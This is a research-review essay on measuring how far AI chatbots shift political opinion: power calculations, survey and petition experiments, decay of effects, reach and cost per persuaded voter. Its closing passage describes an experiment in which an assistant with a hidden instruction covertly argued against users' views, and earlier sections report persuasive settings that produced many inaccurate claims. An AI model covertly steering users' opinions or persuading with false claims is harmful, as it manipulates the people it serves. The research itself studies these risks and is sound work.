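Measuring participants' opinions beforehand made the eight-week chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues much more precise. Its main comparison was between 1,154 people whose chatbot covertly argued about basic income and 1,412 whose chatbot did not. With groups of that size, a plain comparison of averages has a standard error of about 0.040 SD. The researchers reduced this to 0.018 SD by adjusting for six earlier measures of each participant's opinion on basic income and a few other characteristics, such as trust in the platform. Without the adjustment,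 they would have needed nearly five times as many people for the same precision.

The figure of 0.040 comes from the formula because Velez and colleagues report the adjusted result. As a rough check, a separate test of attitudes to social media on the same platform, which used no controls, had a standard error of 0.043 with 2,550 respondents.

People who have stated an opinion before the trial might stick to it because they have already given it, which would hide real persuasion. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) tested this in six studies by comparing designs with and without an earlier question. Asking beforehand made the estimates substantially more precise and introduced little or no bias. But these were survey experiments, and asking about the same policy every week for three months might make people pay more attention to it.

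An earlier survey also identifies people who are likely to answer a later one. In Broockman and colleagues' figures, 7% of people respond to a first survey, but 75% of those who have completed one online will complete another. Canvassing only people who have already answered therefore wastes far fewer visits on people who will never report an opinion. Together with the index and the placebo, this cut the estimated cost of a canvassing experiment from more than $1 million to about $20,000.

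For $20,000, a study can estimate the effect on people whom canvassers reach with a standard error of 0.045 SD. It can reliably detect an effect of about 0.135 SD, or nearly 7 points on an evenly divided vote. Such a study is affordable for a university department but far too imprecise to detect a shift of a tenth of a point in the electorate.

### From opinions to votes

Ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on what people tell them. A yes-or-no answer discards much of what they could learn, such as whether someone has moved from strong to mild opposition. An opinion index can record that shift, even though the person still votes no.

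When Velez and colleagues treated one of their survey items as a vote on basic income, the standard error was 1.36 percentage points, even with the earlier answers as controls. Without those controls, the standard error would have been about 2 points in an evenly divided group of this size. So the controls removed roughly half of the variance on the yes-or-no item, compared with about four-fifths on the index.

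To detect a shift of 1 point with an expected t-statistic of 3, the standard error would have to fall from 1.36 points to a third of a point. That takes nearly 17 times as many people (1.36/0.333, squared), or about 43,000 completed responses. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations and got 2,566 responses, about one for every 1,940 invitations. At that rate, 43,000 responses would take about 83 million invitations, but the three states where they recruited had only 12.1 million registered voters with a usable email address.

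The figures of 43,000 and 83 million are extrapolations from the standard error and recruitment in Velez and colleagues' study, which published neither number. The 83 million may be much too high for other studies, because this one emailed strangers and asked them to adopt a new chatbot and use it for three months, which is a demanding request. A company could randomize among people who already use its product and would need to invite them only to the surveys. To detect a tenth of a point, it would still need about 4.3 million responses, 100 times the 43,000.

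Very large trials are also vulnerable to errors that adding participants cannot reduce. Broockman and colleagues warn that treatment can affect who answers the final survey. Phone calls supporting one candidate, for example, may put the other candidate's supporters off answering. Suppose a chatbot changes nobody's mind in an evenly divided group but annoys 2% of those who oppose its position into skipping the survey. Of every 100 people, 50 supporters and 49 opponents remain, so support appears to have risen by half a point. With millions of responses, that error would look like a precise and highly significant effect, five times as large as the tenth-of-a-point effect the trial was meant to detect.

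An earlier survey also lets researchers check whether the people who drop out of the two groups held different opinions at the start. Matching response rates would not be enough, since a chatbot could drive away as many opponents as it attracts supporters. To trust an estimate of a tenth of a point, researchers would have to rule out imbalances of about the same size.

### Why small studies exaggerate when they succeed

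Most researchers will run smaller trials than the planning rule requires. These trials will usually miss a small effect, and when they do detect one, their estimates of it will be too large, as in the hypothetical retail trial with 200,000 people.

Suppose that an AI system shifts a vote by 1 percentage point and that many research teams test it, each with 1,000 people per group. Each team's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it is statistically significant in a two-sided 5% test only if it is at least 4.4 points from zero. About 7% of the teams will get a significant estimate. On average, these estimates will be 5.3 times the size of the true effect, and about one in nine will have the wrong sign, making the AI appear to drive voters away from the side it argued for. This happens even if no team makes a mistake, because an accurate estimate of 1 point is too small to be significant.

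Gelman and Carlin call the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect the exaggeration ratio. At 80% power it is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and below about 10% even the direction of a significant result is unreliable.

Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a 2007 analysis of 2,972 American survey respondents. Among parents whom interviewers had rated most attractive, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on births led them to expect a true difference well below 1 point. If it were 1 point, statistically significant estimates from a study like this would overstate its size eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.1 of a point, they would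 overstate it 77-fold on average and have the wrong sign 46% of the time.

Exaggerated results can also lead researchers to make the next trial too small. Journals and newspapers are more interested in significant findings, and researchers often plan a study around the effect that an earlier one reported. An evaluator who read that AI had moved a vote by 5 points would recruit 1,800 people per group, but would need 45,000 per group if the true effect were 1 point. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend taking the assumed effect from a broad review of outside evidence and repeating the calculation for several plausible values.

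Their method depends on guessing the quantity that the study is meant to measure. Gelman wrote that he would not use it in practice and saw its value as mainly rhetorical, which surprised the psychologist Lakens (2025) because the 2014 article had recommended it forcefully. Readers can still use a guess to recognize when a study was too small for its published estimate to be taken at face value, but not to work out how much to subtract from that estimate.

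The eight-week trial's estimate on the opinion index, 0.034 SD with a standard error of 0.018, narrowly passed the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had preregistered, which required an estimate of about 0.030. If the true effect was 0.015, any estimate that passed would have been at least about twice the true effect. Their estimate for a single openly persuasive conversation, 0.36 SD with a standard error of 0.027, is much less likely to be exaggerated in this way. It was 13 times its standard error, so it would have passed even if it had been far smaller.

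## Measuring how far one conversation moves opinion

Researchers can measure the effect of one persuasive conversation far more precisely than the effect of a campaign. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people, randomly assign some to receive a persuasive message, and then ask everyone's opinion. Velez and colleagues tested a single open conversation in much the same way as part of their eight-week trial.

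### The method, step by step

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to do online tasks, and collected 76,977 responses in three experiments. The version published in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357 participants, fewer than the number of responses, apparently because many took part more than once.

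Each participant first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned most of them at random to one of 19 AI models, which had instructions to argue for the statement using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. If average agreement rises from 50 to 62 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 52 in the comparison group, the effect is 10 points, not 12, because some answers would have changed anyway.

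Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between groups. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion, and the main results held. A month after the first experiment, they asked participants for their opinions again.

This design avoids most of the problems that defeated the advertising trials. Everyone in the persuasion group has the conversation, so people who never saw the message do not dilute the average. The researchers ask about the same subject the chatbot discussed, within minutes of the conversation, before participants can forget the arguments or hear the other side.

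The gain in precision is large. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated from an experiment with 5,198 people that a chatbot shifted views on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. The standard error was 0.027, which gives a t-statistic of about 13. Lewis and Rao's typical retail campaign had an expected t-statistic of only 3.3 with 2 million people. If Chen and colleagues' estimate is right, an experiment a twentieth of the size of theirs would still have had an expected t-statistic of 3.

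### How large the effects are

Across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on the 100-point scale. The effect depended heavily on the model's training and instructions. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equal in size but with different final training, differed by 3.5 points. Instructions to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

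The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings produced an effect of 15.9 points. Almost 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. An evaluator who tests a model only with its ordinary instructions may therefore badly underestimate how persuasive a determined operator could make it.

Opinions about politicians seem harder to move than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, over 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved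 likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In the British experiments on policy, the average effect on people who initially disagreed was 15.2 points. The effect on voters fell by more than half when the chatbots could not use facts, according to *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025).

These numbers don't show whether AI persuades better than a person would. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly and found a difference of 0.02 SD in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. AI can still move opinion when this difference is zero, for example if a chatbot and a human writer each move it by 10 points. The results also varied a lot between studies and, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the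 AI persuasion?*, depended largely on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Newer models have beaten much stronger human persuaders. In their 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. On policy questions, AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

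Speed probably explains most of this advantage. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The format may also have held the debaters back, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. AI's lead in a text chat is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a canvasser on a doorstep.

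Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with video instead. In their first experiment, a three-minute film of a teacher explaining why he supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants moved opinion by 0.349 scale points, about as much as the chatbot did (0.363). In the second, 5,267 people either talked to a newer chatbot or watched a real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement on one of three issues. The chatbot moved opinion no more than the advertisements did, and slightly less on the five-point scale.

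This is hard to reconcile with the experiments on voters, whose effects Tadepalli describes as several times as large as those of typical political advertisements. But that comparison uses advertisements from other experiments, with different participants and questions. Chen and colleagues' test is fairer because they randomly assigned people to a chatbot or an advertisement within the same experiment, although their chatbots were older than the ones that beat the debaters.

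Researchers also disagree about whether a conversation persuades more than a single message. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personalized messages over a generic one. Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-4o's advantage in conversation was 2.9 points, out of a total effect of about 10, and detecting that advantage takes about 12 times as many people as detecting the total effect.

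### What a ten-point shift means

An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement can occur without anyone changing sides, so it can't be read as 10% of people switching. If everyone in a group moves from 30 to 40, the average rises by 10 points but everyone is still opposed. The average also rises by 10 points if a fifth of the group jumps from 25 to 75 and the rest don't move, but then a fifth of the group has switched sides, which would matter far more in a referendum.

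Some researchers report both the average change in opinion and the change in the share of people who support a policy. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chatbot's effect was about 9 points on an index rescaled from five points to 0–100. Support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points, although the index also included two other questions. For Velez and colleagues, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD corresponded to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. An evaluator who wants to estimate votes therefore needs the share of people who switched sides, and cannot work it out from the average.

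That share needs a comparison group too. In the 2026 contest, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human. Some opponents would probably have answered differently when asked again, even without hearing any argument, so talking with AI did not cause all of these changes.

### How much survives

Every follow-up found a smaller effect than the researchers had measured at first.

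| Study | Time since the conversation | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | Not comparable | Not comparable | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, policy views | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |

Petrova reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained some weeks later. The effect of the teacher's video fell from 0.349 to 0.196 scale points, about the same rate of decline as for Chen and colleagues' chatbot, so there is no sign that opinions formed in conversation with AI fade especially quickly.

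Most of the loss seems to come early. If an effect shrank by 60% every month, only 1% of it would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. In the 2026 study, 14% remained, which suggests that some people changed their minds fairly permanently, though the two studies used different models and issues. The 14% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect.

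Late effects are hard to measure because they are small and because some participants drop out before the follow-up. Detecting a shift of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many people as detecting one of 12.9. Chen and colleagues got answers from 3,412 of their original 5,198 participants. The 2026 follow-up reached 2,782 people, about two-thirds of those who had discussed policy, and the researchers had not preregistered it.

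How much decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before an election, so the effects only need to last until the vote. A persuader who wanted to change a country's views on immigration permanently would have to hold repeated conversations, and these experiments do not show whether the effects of those would add up.

### Paid listeners who may guess the purpose

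The people in these experiments had agreed to take part in a paid study, and they engaged with political arguments that many of them would otherwise have ignored. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven, which took about nine minutes. In the 2026 contest the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. This suggests that people will tolerate such conversations once they are in one, but not that they would start one on their own. The researchers regard long political conversations as hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

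Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for a policy, and is then asked the same question about it again, can easily guess which answer that is. People in the comparison group get no such hint, so some of the measured effect could be politeness. Researchers call this a demand effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues answer that politeness would hardly last for months. The lasting effect does show that at least part of the original effect was real, because someone who was only being agreeable in November has no reason to repeat the answer in September. But six-sevenths of the effect had gone by then, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of that loss was persuasion that faded and how much was agreement that was never sincere.

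Comparing AI with human persuaders helps more. Participants in both groups received the same pay and answered the same questions, and neither group knew who they were talking to. Any politeness should inflate both effects by a similar amount and mostly cancel out when the two are compared. So the claim that AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points in this setting is more secure than the claim that it moved opinion by 13 points.

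Participants' expectations can also lower the estimates. The American, Canadian and Polish voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put them on their guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants in which short warnings cut the effect of AI persuasion by 48%. Knowing only that the speaker is an AI seems to matter much less. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and the difference in its immediate effect was 0.00 scale points (standard error 0.033).

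When participants know that an experiment is measuring persuasion, politeness may inflate the measured effect and suspicion may reduce it. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the balance could easily differ between a chatbot that argues openly and an assistant with hidden instructions.

### From opinions to actions

Researchers can address some of these doubts by observing what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition, so politeness alone is unlikely to explain the signatures.

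The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about a neutral subject. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total. In the 2026 contest, people could donate real money to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

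These results show that a conversation can affect more than survey answers, but not that its effect on opinion predicts its effect on action. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

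Those correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only 15 conditions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The study's other findings are stronger evidence. Conditions in which people reported learning more produced larger shifts in opinion, but not more signatures. Arguing from information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

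One explanation is that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinion shifted mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from those who did. A campaign that wants its own supporters to turn out could gain a good deal from AI without changing anyone's opinion, and a survey of opinions alone would not detect that gain.

Opinions can also change without any visible effect on behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could both strengthen and weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Participants who had heard the case against a theory then wrote noticeably different mock social media posts, but those who had heard the case for it did not, even though their beliefs had changed.

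The actions in all these experiments are small. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and in the donation experiment nobody could give away more than the £1 they had just received. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Petition experiments also can't show whether a conversation can change a vote, which takes more effort and comes after weeks of other people's arguments.

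### Judging a message by how persuasive it looks

Some evaluations ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changes their opinion. This is quicker and cheaper, since one person can rate dozens of messages. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classified its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion. They cite research showing that the messages people rate as effective are rarely the ones that change attitudes, so the ratings could be far too high or far too low.

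How persuasive people rate a message can differ from how much it changes their opinions. A reader who already favours a tram line may admire an eloquent speech for it and rate it highly without changing her opinion. Her neighbour may find a list of passenger numbers dull and rate it poorly, but still end up less opposed to the line.

Participants' other impressions of a conversation can be just as unreliable. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. In the petition experiments, people's reports of how much they had learned did correlate with changes in their opinions, but they didn't predict who would sign. An evaluator would have had to measure both outcomes to know which one the reports tracked.

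Asking for opinions before and after a message avoids the problem, but the rest of the design still has to be sound. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appears to have used this method to compare AI and human arguments. Chen and colleagues found two weaknesses in the comparison. People who read the human arguments were much more likely to have taken part before, and the analysis compared AI and human authors across different claims instead of on the same claim. If one author got the claims on which people are easiest to move, that author would look more persuasive.

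## Estimating how many people are reached

An evaluator who knows how far one conversation moves opinion still has to estimate how many such conversations take place outside experiments.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and paying attention to it, and then accepts or rejects it. Chen and colleagues adopted this division because nearly all research on AI persuasion had measured only the second step. Zaller also argued that the attentive voters who receive the most messages resist them best.

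### Four factors and a subtraction

The two steps can be written as a product, less a baseline:

net effect = people reached × share who engage × shift per person × share of the shift that lasts − what other persuasion would have achieved anyway

The first two factors cover receiving the message and the next two cover accepting it. The estimate includes a baseline because a campaign without a chatbot would spend its money on something else. If leaflets would have won the campaign 200 votes, only votes beyond those 200 count as the chatbot's effect.

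Suppose a campaign plans to text voters in one state and invite them to talk with its chatbot. Its staff have a low and a high guess for each factor.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who receive the text | 1 million | 3 million | 3 |
| Share who engage | 0.5% | 2% | 4 |
| Shift per person who engages | 3 points | 12 points | 4 |
| Share of the shift that lasts until the vote | 20% | 60% | 3 |
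| Votes won, before the baseline | 30 | 4,320 | 144 |

No factor varies more than fourfold, but the high total is 144 times the low one. Subtracting the 200 votes that leaflets would have won gives a range from a loss of 170 votes to a gain of 4,120, so the staff do not know whether the chatbot would win more votes than the leaflets.

The four guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If each pair of values marks a 90% range, and the errors are proportional and independent, the 90% range for the total spans only about a factor of twelve, from roughly 100 to 1,260 votes. But the errors may not be independent. A well-designed chatbot could get more replies and also persuade more of the people who reply, which would widen the range. If Zaller is right about attentive voters, that would narrow it.

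Even if more survey experiments let the staff measure the shift per person exactly, the full range would still be 36-fold.

### How often people bring politics to a chatbot

Some of the best public figures on the reach of everyday assistants come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request to be told whom or what to vote for. That last share is around 25 conversations in the sample, or fewer if some of the sample came from other countries.

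These shares change quickly. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). An evaluator who used the October figure for elections to estimate that day's share would have been off by a factor of about ten.

These estimates also depend on what counts as politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used a different classification, put politics at about half a percent of US conversations. Anthropic's broad category is more than 11 times as large. The time of year could explain only a little of that gap, since the same analysis found that political use rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May.

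The share of people who discuss elections also depends on how election conversations are distributed among users. Suppose each user has 50 conversations in a month and 0.51% of all conversations are about elections. If those conversations are spread randomly across users, 23% of users have at least one. If the users who discuss elections have ten such conversations each, only 2.6% of users discuss them. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That is some 130 million people. If they all behaved like Claude's users in October, the number who discussed elections in a month could be 29 million in the first case or 3 million in the second.

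Counting conversations can hide how much happens in each one. NPR described Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through every race on his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates against criteria he chose. This would be one conversation in a count like Anthropic's, and perhaps not a request for a recommendation.

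The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar case. Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined. She then asked for links to progressive groups and help with strategic voting, and Claude pointed her to voter guides. A classifier could reasonably label her second request as a request for information, although she still wanted help deciding who to vote for. The true share of people who get something close to voting advice is therefore probably higher than 0.01%.

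Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention. Voters hear less about these contests from other sources, so a chatbot's answer may influence them more. A national average of political conversations would not show these differences between contests.

All these figures count opportunities for persuasion. A secretly steered assistant could try to persuade someone who asks when the polls close, but it might not try, or might not be able to do so discreetly. Velez and colleagues expected their chatbot to mention basic income at least once to nearly everyone assigned to hear about it, but after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of them.

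### What campaigns can buy

A campaign has no such users of its own, so it has to find people and interest them in a conversation. Some campaigns tried this in 2026 with chatbots that sent text messages. Tadepalli cites a CBS News report in which one campaign said that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

At these rates, 1,700 of every 100,000 voters targeted would reply, and between 170 and 340 would stay for an hour. If support rose by a lasting 5 percentage points among everyone who replied, the campaign would gain 85 supporters. If it rose that much only among the people who stayed for an hour, the campaign would gain 9 to 17. Even with exact records of who replied, the campaign would have to decide what counts as engaging, and some of the 1,700 may have replied only to ask it to stop.

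Advertisements reach far more people because viewers don't have to do anything. Campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to Wesleyan Media Project tracking cited by Tadepalli. The project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all advertising for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so the AI-generated advertisements the project had found accounted for less than 3% of the spending.

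Spending is a poor guide to how many people saw the advertisements. Chen and colleagues collected prices from two sources for showing YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Data from Google implied between $2.70 and $8.10 per 1,000 showings, but campaign professionals said they had paid about $50 in the 2024 election. At $50, $187 million buys 3.7 billion showings, and at $2.70 it buys 69 billion. Television has its own prices, and neither total measures how many different people watched.

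The baseline matters more for advertisements than for chatbots. AI makes an advertisement cheaper to produce but not to air. If a campaign would otherwise have hired actors to deliver the same message to the same audience, AI saved it some production costs but may not have persuaded any additional people. The $187 million therefore measures the reach of advertisements that contain AI material, and most of that reach might have existed without AI.

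### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues made the most complete attempt to combine receiving and accepting. They calculated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 for ordinary advertising. Both figures start from their immigration experiment, in which the chatbot and the teacher's video each still raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 percentage points a month later.

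The researchers then discounted the video's effect, because participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would remain in a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 showings. At $50 per 1,000 showings, each persuaded voter would cost $100.

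For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- Advertisements on Meta's platforms that simply invited people to chat cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. With about 5 cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68.
- A second set of Meta advertisements offered $1 for a chat. The researchers spent $96.35 on the advertisements and $168 on gift cards, and got 102 conversations at $2.64 each.
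- On Prolific, the survey website, a conversation cost about $2.39.

They assumed that each conversation had the full 5-point effect, so that 20 conversations persuaded one voter. This gives $74, $53 and $48.

The researchers deliberately favored the chatbot in this comparison, cutting the advertisement's effect to a hundredth and leaving the chatbot's unchanged. They also counted any Meta conversation in which the user wrote at least one message, although the typical participant in the experiment wrote four. Only 73 of the 102 paid conversations reached a second message, and if the others had no effect, the price rises from $53 to about $74. When the researchers compared transcripts, they found the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came from Meta.

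Choosing different inputs from the same evidence changes the estimated price of advertising a thousandfold. In the table, only the $100 figure is Chen and colleagues' own estimate. The other figures are calculated from the inputs they collected.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | $50 per 1,000 showings | $8.10 per 1,000 | $2.70 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $16 | $5.40 |
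| 14% (median answer) | $7.10 | $1.20 | $0.39 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.70 | $0.27 | $0.09 |

With the median expert's answer, ordinary advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter even at the highest price, and the chatbot costs several times as much. The result is weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper. It is better evidence against the fear that a campaign could use them to win votes for almost nothing, since the chatbot cost at least about half as much as advertising even under assumptions that favoured it.

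Chen and colleagues also doubted that a campaign could do this on a large scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost about $264,000 and persuade 5,500 people, and the cheapest source would then be used up. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid advertisement and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. The researchers thought even this estimate might be too high, because people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

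By comparison, they estimated that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them. The two methods persuade almost the same share of people who see an advertisement, at 0.044% for the chatbot and 0.05% for YouTube. The claim that advertising is much easier to scale therefore depends on showing people the same advertisement repeatedly, or on using a discount less pessimistic than 1%. With the median discount, the same month on YouTube would persuade 294,000 people.

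The experiment behind the 5 points used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. If a newer model had twice the lasting effect, each persuaded voter would cost half as much. The cost estimate is also for a single policy. A campaign for a candidate would probably pay more per persuaded voter, because opinions about candidates seem harder to change.

Removing the cost of recruitment would make the largest difference. Nearly all of the $3.68 went on advertisements, and only 5 cents on computing. A company whose chatbot already has millions of users would pay only the 5 cents, or $1 per persuaded voter if the effect were still 5 points. It would still have to bring users to the subject, and people would soon notice an assistant that argued openly for a policy. But the main obstacle Chen and colleagues identified applies much more to campaigns than to the companies that run chatbots.

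### Why exposure is hard to observe

Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025 appeared in public replies on X, where anyone could compare them. Most people use chatbots in private, though, and two voters who ask the same question may get different answers without either seeing the other's. Test questions show only how a chatbot answers an evaluator, and it may answer differently when it has stored details about a user's job, family and earlier opinions.

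Public advertisements often don't disclose their use of AI. Greenwood reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) that the Wesleyan researchers' count of AI advertisements had risen to 220 by mid-October. More than 70% had no disclosure, a share that had barely changed since September, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Ridout and Franz, two members of the project, attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026). Coders can sometimes spot an AI-generated video because it looks strange, but a chatbot-written script performed by a human actor has no visible signs of AI.

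Detection software's mistakes matter most when AI content is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million political posts are AI-generated, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of the posts that people wrote. It flags 27,800 posts, and 19,800 of those are false alarms. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the total and recover the true share of 1%. But if she assumes the false alarm rate is 2%, she will estimate a share of 1.6% when the rate is really 2.5%, and 0.4% when it is really 1.5%. Error rates that a developer measured on last year's models could easily be off by half a percentage point.

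AI companies can attach a record of origin to the images and videos their models produce. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) calls such tools an incomplete solution and points out that most people meet AI content on social media and messaging platforms. So the company that generated a video usually can't tell how many people watched it, and the platform that showed it may not know that AI made it.

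Chatbot companies hold the conversation logs and decide who may study them. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic worked with a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) makes clear that the company chose the three groups itself. Private conversations need careful handling, but a regulator who suspected a company of steering its users would have to rely on that company for the evidence.

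Even complete logs from one company would cover only its own product. They would not show whether a user voted, heard the opposite case from another chatbot, or repeated an argument to her husband. A campaign or foreign government that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no conversation logs with any AI company.

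## Testing persuasion in ordinary use

Researchers who build their own chatbot can read its logs without a company's permission and randomly choose which users it tries to persuade. Velez and colleagues did this in the summer of 2026 to test whether an everyday assistant with a hidden instruction could change its users' opinions.

### The eight-week trial

Their assistant had the usual features of a commercial product, such as web search and voice input, and could import a user's preferences from another chatbot. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and paid those who joined to use the assistant for four weeks, on tasks like planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

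- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of basic income.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to mention basic income briefly, at most once in a conversation, and only where it was relevant. It argued for the policy with opponents, against it with supporters, and for a randomly chosen side with neutral people. The researchers counted any movement towards the assistant's side as positive.

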